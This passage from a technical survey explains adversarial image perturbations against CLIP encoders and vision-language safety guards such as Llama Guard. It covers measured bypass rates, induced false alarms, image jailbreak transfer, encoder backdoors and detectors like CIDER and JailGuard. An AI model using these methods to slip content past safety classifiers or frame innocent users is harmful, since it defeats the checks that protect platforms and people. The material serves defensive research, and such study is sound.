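Rewording a caption can also change its embedding. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which CLIP correctly labels a picture as a dog when the captions begin "a photo of a" but labels it as a frog when they begin "photograph of the". Rewording captions in this way can reduce the accuracy of such models by more than 6%. An operator who rewords the phrase in a similarity guard should therefore choose the threshold again.

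### What contrastive training rewards

Cosines are low in these encoders partly because of how developers train them. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, according to Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. Its training method, called contrastive learning, takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine cᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j. For each image, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

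lossᵢ = −log[ exp(cᵢᵢ/τ) / (exp(cᵢ₁/τ) + exp(cᵢ₂/τ) + … + exp(cᵢₙ/τ)) ]

where the sum runs over all N captions in the batch. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences between cosines. CLIP does the same calculation for each caption against all the images. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the others.

CLIP's training rewards the correct order of the captions within a batch, while a similarity guard depends on the actual value of one cosine. Suppose a batch has 1,000 pairs, τ is 0.01, and an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the other 999. Dividing the difference of 0.20 by τ gives 20, so each wrong caption counts for e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, as much as the right one, and the loss is about 0.000002. Raising the matching cosine to 0.90 would reduce the loss by almost nothing. Lowering it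 to 0.25 would raise the loss to only about 0.0003, but it would change the verdict of the guard in the previous example.

Chowers and colleagues show the same thing geometrically. Once each image is closer to its own caption than to any other, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, even if the image and caption don't overlap. They use this to explain the modality gap, the tendency of images and texts to occupy separate regions of the shared space. For two embeddings of length 1 at distance D, the cosine is 1 − D²/2, so any remaining distance keeps the cosine below 1. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to a distance of about 1.18.

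They also found that moving one group of embeddings towards the other makes a model less likely to change its answer when noise disturbs the embeddings, without lowering its ordinary accuracy. The noise was random or came from causes such as rewording and rounding. An attacker who chooses the pixel changes can do much more harm than such noise, so the result doesn't show whether the adjustment would protect a guard.

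SigLIP, a later encoder from Google, uses a different loss. As *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) summarises it, SigLIP replaces the comparison across the batch with a separate yes/no judgement for each pair. In symbols, the loss for a pair is

log(1 + exp(−z(tc + b)))

where c is the cosine, z is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and training learns t and b. This loss does depend on the actual value of each cosine, so SigLIP should suit a fixed threshold better than CLIP does.

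But neither loss compares an image with slightly altered copies of itself. If each colour value in a 224 × 224 photo can move up to eight steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings (fewer near black or white), and the photo has up to 17¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ versions. That number has about 185,000 digits, so a training set could include only a tiny fraction of the versions. The encoder might still treat them all alike, because networks do generalise to pictures outside their training data, but ordinary contrastive training doesn't require it to.

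### Why a frozen encoder passes on its weaknesses

Training an encoder is expensive, so developers often download one and freeze it, keeping its weights fixed while they train the parts built on top. In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) note that most vision-language models are made this way. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) reports that developers also use CLIP this way in safety-critical applications.

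A guard on a frozen encoder computes h(E(x)) for an image x, where E is the encoder and h is the head, the part that turns an embedding into a verdict. The head receives only the embedding, so if a perturbation gives a handgun photo exactly the same embedding as a harmless picture, every possible head returns the same verdict for both. In the three-number example, the perturbed photo's embedding was (2, 0, 1). A developer could retrain the head to flag that point, but the guard would then also flag any teapot or hairdryer with the same embedding. Exact collisions are probably rare, but a head that gave different verdicts for nearly identical embeddings would itself be fragile.

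The slope of the guard's score with respect to one colour value shows what retraining can change:

∂s/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂h/∂eₖ) × (∂eₖ/∂xᵢ)

Here eₖ is the k-th number in the embedding. Retraining the head changes the first factor, which is how much each embedding number affects the head's output. It doesn't change the second factor, which is how easily a pixel change moves that number, because that depends on the encoder. The head can learn to rely less on the numbers that are easiest to move, but if those numbers also help identify weapons, the guard will become worse at detecting weapons.

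In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested a frozen CLIP encoder with a small trained classifier on top. They measured the mean squared change to the colour values needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Then they trained the system further on perturbed images, presumably changing only the classifier, since they describe the encoder as frozen. On photos of food, the mean squared change needed roughly doubled. At 400 × 400 pixels, the typical change to a colour value rose from 0.20 to 0.29 of one colour step. That is still far too small for a person to see, though an ordinary image file couldn't store it exactly. A ResNet-50 image classifier, which the team trained in full, tolerated about 33 times as much mean squared change after the same treatment, or nearly two steps.

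Training the head made more difference on another task, identifying which AI image generator had made a picture, where the tolerated mean squared change rose by a factor of 16 to 22. At 400 × 400 pixels, though, the typical tolerated change was still only about a quarter of a step. Training the head can help, sometimes a lot, but the tolerance started so low that the system remained easy to fool.

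Vision-language models seem to have the same problem. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA, an open vision-language model, to give correct answers about perturbed images. This training produced "a completely crashed model" when LLaVA used ordinary CLIP as its encoder, but it made LLaVA more robust when the encoder had already been trained to withstand perturbations.

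If a company builds a guard on a public encoder and keeps only the head secret, an attacker who knows which encoder it is has white-box access to everything up to the embedding. The guard also inherits any backdoor planted in the encoder. Someone who puts a few doctored examples into CLIP's training data can teach it to move the embedding of every image with a certain visual mark towards a chosen caption. High accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee that an encoder resists perturbation. In tests by Fox and colleagues, Llama 3.2 Vision answered fewer questions correctly than LLaVA on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under perturbation.

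### Local linearity

Researchers disagree about why trained networks have such steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to people. Szegedy and colleagues originally suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear, while Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are too linear. Engineers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, so around any one image the network behaves much like the weighted sum above.

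If that is right, the slopes at the original image should be enough to find a damaging perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues computed them once for each handwritten digit and moved every pixel up or down by a quarter of the pixel range, depending on the sign of its slope. A network of several layers then misclassified 89.4% of the digits. Training the network on digits with random up-or-down noise only reduced the error rate to 86.2%, while training on the chosen perturbations reduced it to 17.9%. The weighted-sum explanation predicts this difference, because random changes mostly cancel and give the network little practice against changes that add up.

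*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, like a surface made of flat tiles, and a program can find every tile on the line between two images. The original and perturbed images lay on different tiles, and there were more tile edges in the direction of the perturbation than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. It refutes the strict version, in which both images share a tile. But a path can cross a hundred edges and stay nearly straight if each bend is slight, and the paper's edge counts don't measure how sharp the bends are. The looser claim, that slopes at the original image are a good guide to nearby ones, could therefore still be true, though it doesn't explain why training produces those slopes.

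### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the slopes are there because they help. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0

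and robustly useful if this holds even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

average of the minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not after changes too small to see. For example, if most cat photos in a collection had a faint texture that changed pixel colours by only one step, a network trained only for accuracy would learn to use it to recognise cats. An attacker could then erase or reverse the texture without anyone noticing.

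To test this, they gave each training photo from CIFAR-10 a slight perturbation that made an ordinary network assign it to another class. They then relabelled every photo with its new class, so a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified unaltered photos well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in photos of real cats. This would explain transfer too, since networks trained separately on similar data would learn the same patterns.

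A second experiment used a network already trained to resist perturbations to remove such patterns from the training images as far as possible. Ordinary training on the filtered images produced a fairly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, but their network classified only 2.0% of images correctly at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on perturbed images. They found that the filtered images still contained non-robust features.

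Their main objection is that some perturbations don't use real patterns in the data. They call these adversarial bugs, blind spots of one network. To identify the bugs, they trained more copies of the same network from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation also affected the copies. When they deliberately made perturbations that didn't transfer to the copies, random flips, crops and small rotations returned about 86% of the images to their original label. With ordinary perturbations, about 95% kept the false label. Bugs were common at small perturbation budgets, and patterns from the data dominated at larger ones. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes in a footnote, so these findings narrow their theory more than they refute it.

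Human and non-human features may also be less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur alongside patterns people recognise.

### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of theories blames the sheer number of colour values. Mathematicians call the underlying effect concentration of measure. If a region fills half of a cube with thousands of dimensions, almost every point in the cube is close to that region. One theorem, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate, applies this to any classifier that assigns less than half the cube to an image's class. The chance that the image is already misclassified, or becomes so after a small change, is at least

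1 − U × exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

where n is the number of values, γ is the mean squared change to each, and U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. For a 96 × 96 colour image and changes of eight steps, πnγ is about 85. If the class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1 and the chance would be practically 100%.

Photos of one thing are far from evenly spread. The team fitted a box around each class in a collection of seed photos and found that at this size it filled roughly e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the available volume. U must then be at least e⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the formula gives a probability far below zero, which is uninformative. The estimate is rough because they had only 300 original photos per class and added flipped, rotated and recompressed copies. But the exponent would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand for the theorem to give a useful result.

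The same team still found that larger pictures were easier to attack. As the pictures grew from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the sturdiest classifiers fell to about a sixth of its original value on the food photos and to less than a twentieth on the AI-generated images. The total squared change rose, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many pixels, but an attacker could spread it more thinly, which makes it harder to see.

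It is also unclear how much the number of inputs contributed to this trend. The system resized every picture to 224 × 224 before encoding it, so CLIP's encoder always received 150,528 values, yet CLIP followed the same trend. The team leaves open whether the trend comes from geometry or from how engineers build networks.

### Overlapping features

Two papers from 2025 develop a newer explanation based on superposition. A network often represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so features share directions and interfere with one another. Suppose 1,000 unrelated features each overlap with the direction for "weapon" by 0.03. If a perturbation changes each feature by 0.01 so that the effects add up, the weapon score shifts by 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.3. On ordinary images, most of these contributions would cancel.

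*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy models and a standard image classifier that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Superposition would help explain why perturbations look like noise, since they would combine traces of many unrelated things. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the work to vision transformers, the type of network in many CLIP encoders. It establishes only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, so a network without it could be vulnerable for other reasons.

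### Too little data

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues argued that learning to resist perturbations takes more examples than learning to be accurate. They proved this for a simplified problem with two overlapping clouds of points in n dimensions. In that problem, one example can be enough to train an accurate classifier, but the number needed to train a robust one grows roughly with √n. Real photos don't form clouds like these, so the proof doesn't establish how much data an image encoder would need.

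CLIP is strong evidence that more data alone would not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. It recognised 76.6% of unaltered pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, but 0% after perturbations of at most 4/255.

More data does seem to help when training includes perturbed images. Among CLIP encoders fine-tuned on perturbed ImageNet pictures after their original training, the best scored 42.5% in the same test. Wang and colleagues trained an encoder on perturbed images from the start, using about a billion image-caption pairs from the web, and it scored 60.0%. That encoder was also larger and learned partly from machine-written captions, so the quantity of data may not explain the whole improvement. The kind of data may matter too. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), fine-tuning on perturbed web images with their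 real captions beat earlier methods that used ImageNet, in one case with only 100,000 pairs, though at a perturbation budget of just 1/255.

### Which explanation fits vision-language encoders?

These explanations can all be partly true. Too little suitable data could lead a network to learn fragile patterns, and near-linearity would let an attacker exploit many of these patterns at once. For vision-language encoders, the data explanation has the most direct support from 2025 and 2026, because researchers changed how CLIP was trained and measured the effect. Their results support using more data in combination with training on perturbed images.

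The evidence for non-robust features in CLIP is more indirect. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that CLIP encoders trained to resist perturbations also give better measures of how similar two pictures look. This would be expected if such training replaces hidden patterns with ones that people use. But the experiments by Crawford and colleagues used small pictures of objects and house numbers, so perturbations of CLIP may not divide into bugs and real patterns in the same proportions.

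If most small perturbations exploit weaknesses specific to one network, cropping an image slightly would often undo them, and a perturbation computed on one guard would seldom fool another. If most exploit patterns that many encoders learn from similar web data, they would survive cropping more often and also fool other guards.

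## How far guards have been measured to fail

The few measurements on actual guards don't fully fit either the theory that perturbations exploit the quirks of one network or the theory that they exploit patterns many encoders learn.

### Two earlier filters

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known child abuse images. It planned to use perceptual hashes, short codes that should stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to compute an embedding, then reduced it to 96 bits. Programmers soon extracted the network from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures with the same code. A harmless picture could therefore match an entry on the list, and a small change to a listed picture could give it a new code. Apple had planned further checks before reporting anyone.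 It abandoned the project in 2022. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists perceptual hashing among the systems on which researchers have demonstrated attacks.

The image generator Stable Diffusion came with an embedding-based filter in 2022. The filter computed the cosine similarity between each generated picture's CLIP embedding and 17 stored concepts, and blocked the picture if any similarity exceeded that concept's threshold. It was much like the crude handgun guard, but with 17 phrases instead of one. Later that year, Rando and colleagues worked out how the filter operated and found that it covered sexual content but ignored violence and gore. That failure was a gap in coverage and didn't involve altered pixels. But the filter ran on users' own computers, so anyone could get white-box access to it.

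### Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision

In 2024, Chi and colleagues altered the images in the prompts of 100 harmful conversations to make the guard as likely as possible to output "safe". They tested the guard separately on judging prompts and judging answers. When it judged answers, they changed only the image in the prompt and kept the harmful answer the same.

| Largest change to any colour value | Harmful prompts judged safe | Harmful answers judged safe |
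|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

Some of these conversations would have passed the guard without any perturbation. Of the 79 prompts it caught in their original form, 49 (62%) got past it at 8/255. Of the 94 answers it caught, 16 (17%) did. In a sample of 100, the 70% and the 22% could each be off by eight or nine points through chance, but the gap between them is much larger.

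A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the picture with any other, such as an empty beach. The guard still blocked 18% of the prompts, presumably because their wording was harmful without the picture or because the search missed a picture that would have worked. The miss rate rose by 61 percentage points in total, and changes within 8/255 account for 49 of them.

The answer check held up better because most of its evidence is text. In the earlier example of the lamp and the handgun, the question "how do I buy this?" doesn't mention a weapon, so the verdict on the prompt depends on the picture. If the answer explains how to buy a handgun without a background check, changing the pixels can't remove that text. Chi and colleagues conclude that the guard relies mainly on the answer when it has one.

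Their experiment with text supports this. In 100 other conversations, without images, they searched for strings of characters that would make the guard output "safe". Adding such a string to the user's prompt raised the share of harmful answers judged safe from 16% to 30%, and adding it to the answer raised the share to 75%. So the answer check can be fooled, but attackers can seldom do this because they would have to make the answering model write the string.

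Some answers are also harmful only because of the image they respond to. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an AI model whether an image is good to post on Twitter. The perturbation makes the model mistake a prohibited image for a wholesome one, so it replies that the image is fine. A guard that relies mainly on the reply would not flag it.

Meta calls its results "a reasonable upper-bound" on the guard's weakness in practice, because the test gave the attacker the guard's weights and the exact answer the guard would judge. A real attacker often wouldn't see that answer, since the guard would have blocked it. But anyone can download the weights, so the prompt test was realistic. Chi and colleagues also used only one search method and stopped after at most 100 steps, and a failed search doesn't prove that no damaging perturbation exists. For these 100 prompts, 70% is therefore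 a lower bound on the share that an attacker with the weights could get past the guard at 8/255.

Chi and colleagues recommend checking both prompts and answers, and training the guard on perturbed inputs. For safety-critical uses, they also recommend restricting images or adding a text-only guard. Meta didn't test the prompt and answer checks together, but its figures suggest that if the same image had to get past both, no more than about 22 of the 100 conversations would pass at a perturbation size of 8/255. A text-only guard isn't affected by perturbed pixels because it doesn't see the image, but this also means it can't tell what "this" refers to in "how do I buy this?".

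### What developers report for newer guards

Meta doesn't seem to have published a similar test for Llama Guard 4. Its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, warns that adversarial attacks might bypass the guard, but gives accuracy figures only for ordinary inputs. Its developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, has no robustness figures either. Hugging Face recently counted about 155,000 downloads of the model in a month, so many people may be running it without knowing how well it resists perturbations.

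The guards' accuracy is worrying even without image perturbations. When judging answers in conversations with one image, Llama Guard 4 flagged 41% of the harmful answers and 9% of the harmless ones. According to its model card, its recall is 10 points higher than Llama Guard 3 Vision's, so the older guard must have flagged about 31% of the harmful answers. Yet Chi and colleagues had reported 91.6% recall for Llama Guard 3 Vision on the same task, using another of Meta's internal test sets. The newer figures give every category of harm equal weight, which may explain part of the difference. On material like that in the newer test set, either guard would miss most harmful answers.

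There are few published white-box tests of other dedicated guards from 2025 and 2026. Some developers may report one in their own documentation, but the only such study to get much attention is about false alarms.

### Forcing false alarms

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, by researchers at Zhejiang University and the phone maker OPPO, measured how often perturbations made guards block harmless requests. It tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM on 100 everyday pictures from each of two public collections. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write ten plausible requests for each picture, such as removing the background or reading a logo. They didn't use these requests when computing the perturbations, since an attacker who posts perturbed pictures online can't know what users will ask about them.

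The perturbations succeeded between 70% and 81% of the time at 8/255, depending on the guard and the collection, and between 76% and 86% at 16/255. On the unaltered pictures, the guards raised false alarms at most 0.4% of the time. However, the researchers had already replaced any request that set off an alarm when paired with the original picture, so the 0.4% isn't an estimate of how often these guards err in normal use.

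Llama Guard 3 Vision also flagged perturbed images submitted without any text, 75% of them in one collection and 78% in the other. An attacker could even choose the category of harm. When the perturbation targeted "violent crimes", the guard assigned that category about 81% of the time. If a service suspends or reports users according to the category of harm, a false label could hurt an innocent user more than a blocked request would.

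Chi and colleagues doubted that this was a useful goal, and they are right about users attacking the guard from their own accounts, who gain nothing from having their own requests blocked. But an attacker can also target other people. In 2021, Apple's project had already raised the prospect of planted matches. In October 2024, a month before Meta's report, Qingzhao Zhang, Xiong and Mao also described how false positives in text guards could deny service to legitimate users. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* shows that the attack is feasible with white-box access, but not that anyone has used it.

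Simple image processing helped only a little. At 8/255, perturbations against Llama Guard 3 Vision caused false alarms 78.4% of the time on one of the collections. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered this to 71.2%, Gaussian blur to 67.0%, and average smoothing, which replaces each value with the average of its neighbours, to 61.4%. Even smoothing prevented only about one in five of the false alarms. The researchers apparently computed the perturbations without planning for this processing, so an attacker who expected it would probably succeed more often. They also don't report whether blurring made the guard miss more harmful content, which an operator would need to know before blurring every upload.

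The paper calls the perturbations imperceptible but includes no test with human viewers. It relies on side-by-side examples and on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two pictures look, which averaged 0.21 at 8/255 and 0.31 at 16/255. The researchers consider these scores low but give no baseline, such as the score of an ordinary JPEG copy. Given Redgrave and Czajka's results at only 4.8 steps, "easy to overlook" would be a safer description at 8/255, and even that is doubtful at 16/255.

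### Do perturbations carry over to other models?

An attacker who can't download a guard needs perturbations computed on another guard to work on it too. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, perturbations computed on one of the four guards fooled another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The paper presents this as an advantage for an attacker who wants to disrupt a rival's service without affecting their own. It also limits the damage, because a picture posted online would affect only services that use the targeted guard.

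These perturbations mostly survived smoothing and compression but didn't transfer to other networks. Neither simple theory predicts this combination. Apparently, a pattern can be coarse enough to survive blurring and still affect only one network.

Differences between vision encoders can't fully explain this kind of failure to transfer, although the researchers give them as the reason in the guards' case. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models with images designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The images always worked on the models they were computed for and almost never on others, even when the models had the same vision encoder. Computing one image against eight models at once didn't improve transfer.

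An image made for one model transferred only to near-copies of it, and only partially. When the same encoder, language model and untrained connector (the part that passes image information to the language model) were trained with extra data, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated the answers at 40% to 60% on a scale of harmful usefulness, compared with about 15% before the attack and about 87.5% on the model the image was made for. The image didn't work at all against a version whose connector had been trained in a separate first stage. Only images computed on eight models very similar to the target transferred strongly.

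Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation, starting from two simple networks. The score of the first is

f(x) = **w** · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the network's internal list of numbers for the input x and **w** is a list of weights. The second network stores the same information in a different arrangement, described by a matrix Q. Its internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀ**w**, so its score is

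(Qᵀ**w**) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = **w** · φ(x)

The two networks give every input the same score, so any altered input that fools one also fools the other. Now suppose that someone changes the internal numbers directly, by adding **d** to them. The first network's score shifts by **w** · **d**, but the second's shifts by **w** · (Q**d**). If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and **d** is the most damaging change to the first network, the average size of the second shift relative to the first is about

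√(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096, this is about 0.012. A change that moves the first network's score by 10 would typically move the second's by about 0.12, and half the time in the wrong direction.

In many vision-language models, the connector inserts the image encoder's output among the language model's internal activations. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that an image acts on the language model more like a change to its activations than like an ordinary input. They found that image jailbreaks did transfer between models whose internal representations of images were similar enough. In image classifiers, pixel changes transferred well between networks trained from different random starting points, while changes to activations mostly didn't. However, the pixel changes were at least a quarter of the full range, so that experiment doesn't bear directly on subtle perturbations.

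Pixels are inputs too, so by the first half of the proof, two vision-language models that responded identically to every picture would also fall for the same altered pictures. The explanation therefore works only if models that agree on ordinary pictures disagree on strange ones. That is plausible, because developers train each connector separately. It would also explain why Schaeffer and colleagues saw no transfer to the version that had the same encoder but a connector they had trained differently.

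More recent studies have found much stronger transfer, but for attacks with a different aim. Zhang and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, used public CLIP encoders to compute perturbations that make a model mistake one picture for another, then tested them on six commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or accept explicit images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. A fooled model responds as it was trained to, but to the wrong picture, so training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help.

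That difference in aim would explain much of the disagreement between the results. According to Zhang and colleagues, jailbreak images transfer unreliably, while images that cause misrecognition transfer consistently because they target visual representations that many models share. If a perturbation gives a photo of a handgun the embedding of a hairdryer, any language model that can use the encoder's output will describe a hairdryer. A jailbreak image has to make the language model write something it would normally refuse, and how an odd embedding affects that refusal probably varies from model to model.

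Attack success also depends on the method, the encoder and how success is defined. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) found that two older methods succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on closed models under a strict similarity threshold. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) found a success rate of 82% on a CLIP encoder and between 39% and 52% on three other encoders, in a small comparison described as indicative. Transfer between encoders may therefore weaken gradually as they become less alike.

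The low transfer in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* is weak evidence that a guard with secret weights is safe, because the researchers computed each false-alarm perturbation on a single guard and had no reason to make it work on others. A content guard has to recognise what a picture shows, so it should be vulnerable to perturbations that make it misrecognise the picture. The false-alarm perturbations worked this way, by making harmless pictures resemble unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose models rather than dedicated guards. A transfer test on dedicated guards, using perturbations designed to transfer, would probably give a figure well above 4%, but nobody seems to have published one.

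Strong transfer can also work against an attacker who wants help from a chatbot. If the guard and the answering model both misidentify a handgun as a hairdryer, the request gets through, but the answer will be about hairdryers. The attacker needs a picture that misleads the guard but not the answering model, which may be harder when the two have the same encoder, as Llama Guard 4 and the Llama 4 models do. An attacker who wants to cause false alarms or get a prohibited picture past a moderation system only needs to mislead the guard.

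## How perturbation detectors work and what they report

A working perturbation detector lets a service reject a tampered picture even if the content guard mistakes a handgun in it for a hairdryer. Each detector relies on an assumption about how tampered pictures differ from ordinary ones. Developers have mostly designed detectors for jailbreak images, and some detectors would probably miss perturbations that make a guard misjudge what a picture shows.

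### Denoising the picture

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) describe CIDER, a detector that runs before the answering model, in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They noticed that jailbreak images had embeddings closer to the text of harmful requests than ordinary photos did. The cosine similarity varied too much between requests for a fixed threshold to work, so CIDER measures how far the similarity falls when a denoiser cleans up the image.

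The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from pictures in many small steps. CIDER runs it for 350 steps and computes a new embedding after every 50. It rejects the request if, at any of these seven checks,

cos(E_text, E_original) − cos(E_text, E_denoised) > τ

Suppose τ is 0.02. If denoising lowers an image's similarity to the request from 0.24 to 0.20, CIDER rejects it. If the similarity only falls from 0.18 to 0.17, the image passes.

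Xu and colleagues set τ so that 95% of clean images would pass, using five ImageNet photos and 40 harmful requests. But most real users send harmless questions about the picture they upload. A request for help with a weapon has little to do with a photo of a goldfish, so denoising the photo should barely change its similarity to the request. The question "what breed is this dog?" does match its photo, and 350 steps of denoising could remove some of the detail that makes it match. CIDER may therefore reject much more than 5% of ordinary questions.

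CIDER's effect on ordinary use suggests that it flags more than 5% of ordinary images. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of everyday questions about images, adding CIDER lowered the models' scores by about 30%. Xu and colleagues think this is because CIDER refuses whenever it flags an image. If it had flagged only 5% of the images, the loss should have been much smaller. Passing on the denoised image instead of refusing hardly affected the scores, but it gave much weaker protection.

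In the main test, CIDER caught 79.69% of the pairs of a harmful request and a tampered image. The paper describes 800 pairs made from 160 requests, which implies five images, but there may have been only four, because 510 detections out of 640 gives 79.69% and no whole number out of 800 does. With so few images, even hundreds of pairs are little evidence of how CIDER would handle new images. For example, a detector that always caught four images out of five and always missed the fifth would score 80%. CIDER caught 81.37% of pairs with requests from another collection and 93.87% with images from a second attack method.

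The tampered images got harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5 in 60% of cases without CIDER and in none with it. CIDER missed about a fifth of the pairs, so those pairs must have failed against LLaVA-1.5 anyway. For MiniGPT-4, CIDER reduced the rate from 57% to 9%. The paper reports no adaptive attack.

CIDER also flags an image only when denoising lowers its similarity to the user's text. Suppose someone perturbs a photo of a handgun to get it past a guard, which lowers its cosine with the user's text from 0.30 to 0.25. If denoising restored the cosine to 0.30, the difference in CIDER's rule would be −0.05, and the photo would pass. CIDER would probably miss many induced false alarms too, because the user's text is something like "remove the background" and the perturbation isn't designed to bring the image closer to it.

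### Comparing answers and redrawing pictures

JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input, has the model answer each one, and checks how much the answers differ. A small change may stop a tampered image from working as an attack, so the model might comply with some copies and refuse others. The answers to an ordinary input should be much the same across copies.

JailGuard only works if the model would refuse the request without the attack. A model with weak safety training may comply with every altered copy of the input, so its answers agree and JailGuard doesn't flag the attack. In tests by Xu and colleagues, JailGuard caught 94% of attacks on GPT-4V, OpenAI's early image-reading model, but only 39.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and 32.25% on InstructBLIP, which need more protection. It also took eight to nine times the model's normal processing time, while CIDER added about one second.

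JailGuard also relies on perturbations being fragile, but the false-alarm perturbations in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* mostly survived blurring and compression. If a perturbation works on every altered copy of an image, the answers will agree, so JailGuard will have no disagreement to detect.

MirrorCheck has the model describe the picture, gives the description to an image generator, and compares the embeddings of the original and generated pictures. If a perturbation makes the model describe a handgun as a hairdryer, the generator will draw a hairdryer, which shouldn't match the photo. That makes MirrorCheck better suited than CIDER to attacks on recognition. But it would miss the attack if the perturbation also affected the encoder used for the comparison, so that the perturbed handgun and the drawn hairdryer had similar embeddings.

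MirrorCheck also depends on the description containing enough detail to recreate an ordinary picture. "A cluttered table" fits many tables, so a harmless photo may not closely resemble the generated one.

### When other teams tested them

Later papers often report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks.

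*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested all three detectors on six kinds of attack. Two of the attacks, VAJM and UMK, perturb pixels, and UMK also alters the text. The table gives the AUROC for VAJM, which perturbs only the image.

| Detector | Protecting LLaVA-1.6 | Protecting Qwen2.5-VL | Protecting CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
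| CIDER | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| JailGuard | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| MirrorCheck | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The CIDER row is hard to reconcile with the original paper, because Xu and colleagues' main test used images from the same attack method. The harmless inputs probably explain much of the difference. Liang and colleagues took their harmless inputs from MM-Vet2, the successor to the benchmark on which CIDER had lowered models' scores by about 30%. These inputs are questions about the picture, which the original calibration left out.

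An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), paired the same five attacks with two different sets of harmless inputs. On LLaVA, JailGuard's average AUROC was 0.73 when the harmless questions came from the SEED-Bench benchmark and 0.48 when they came from MM-Vet2. This may be because SEED-Bench questions are multiple-choice, while MM-Vet2 questions need open-ended answers, which vary more from one copy to the next even without an attack.

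An operator can't use a detector that constantly interrupts ordinary users, so the share of attacks it catches at a low false positive rate matters more than AUROC. At a 1% false positive rate, CIDER caught none of the VAJM images on any of the three models, MirrorCheck caught at most 1.5%, and JailGuard caught at most 5.8%.

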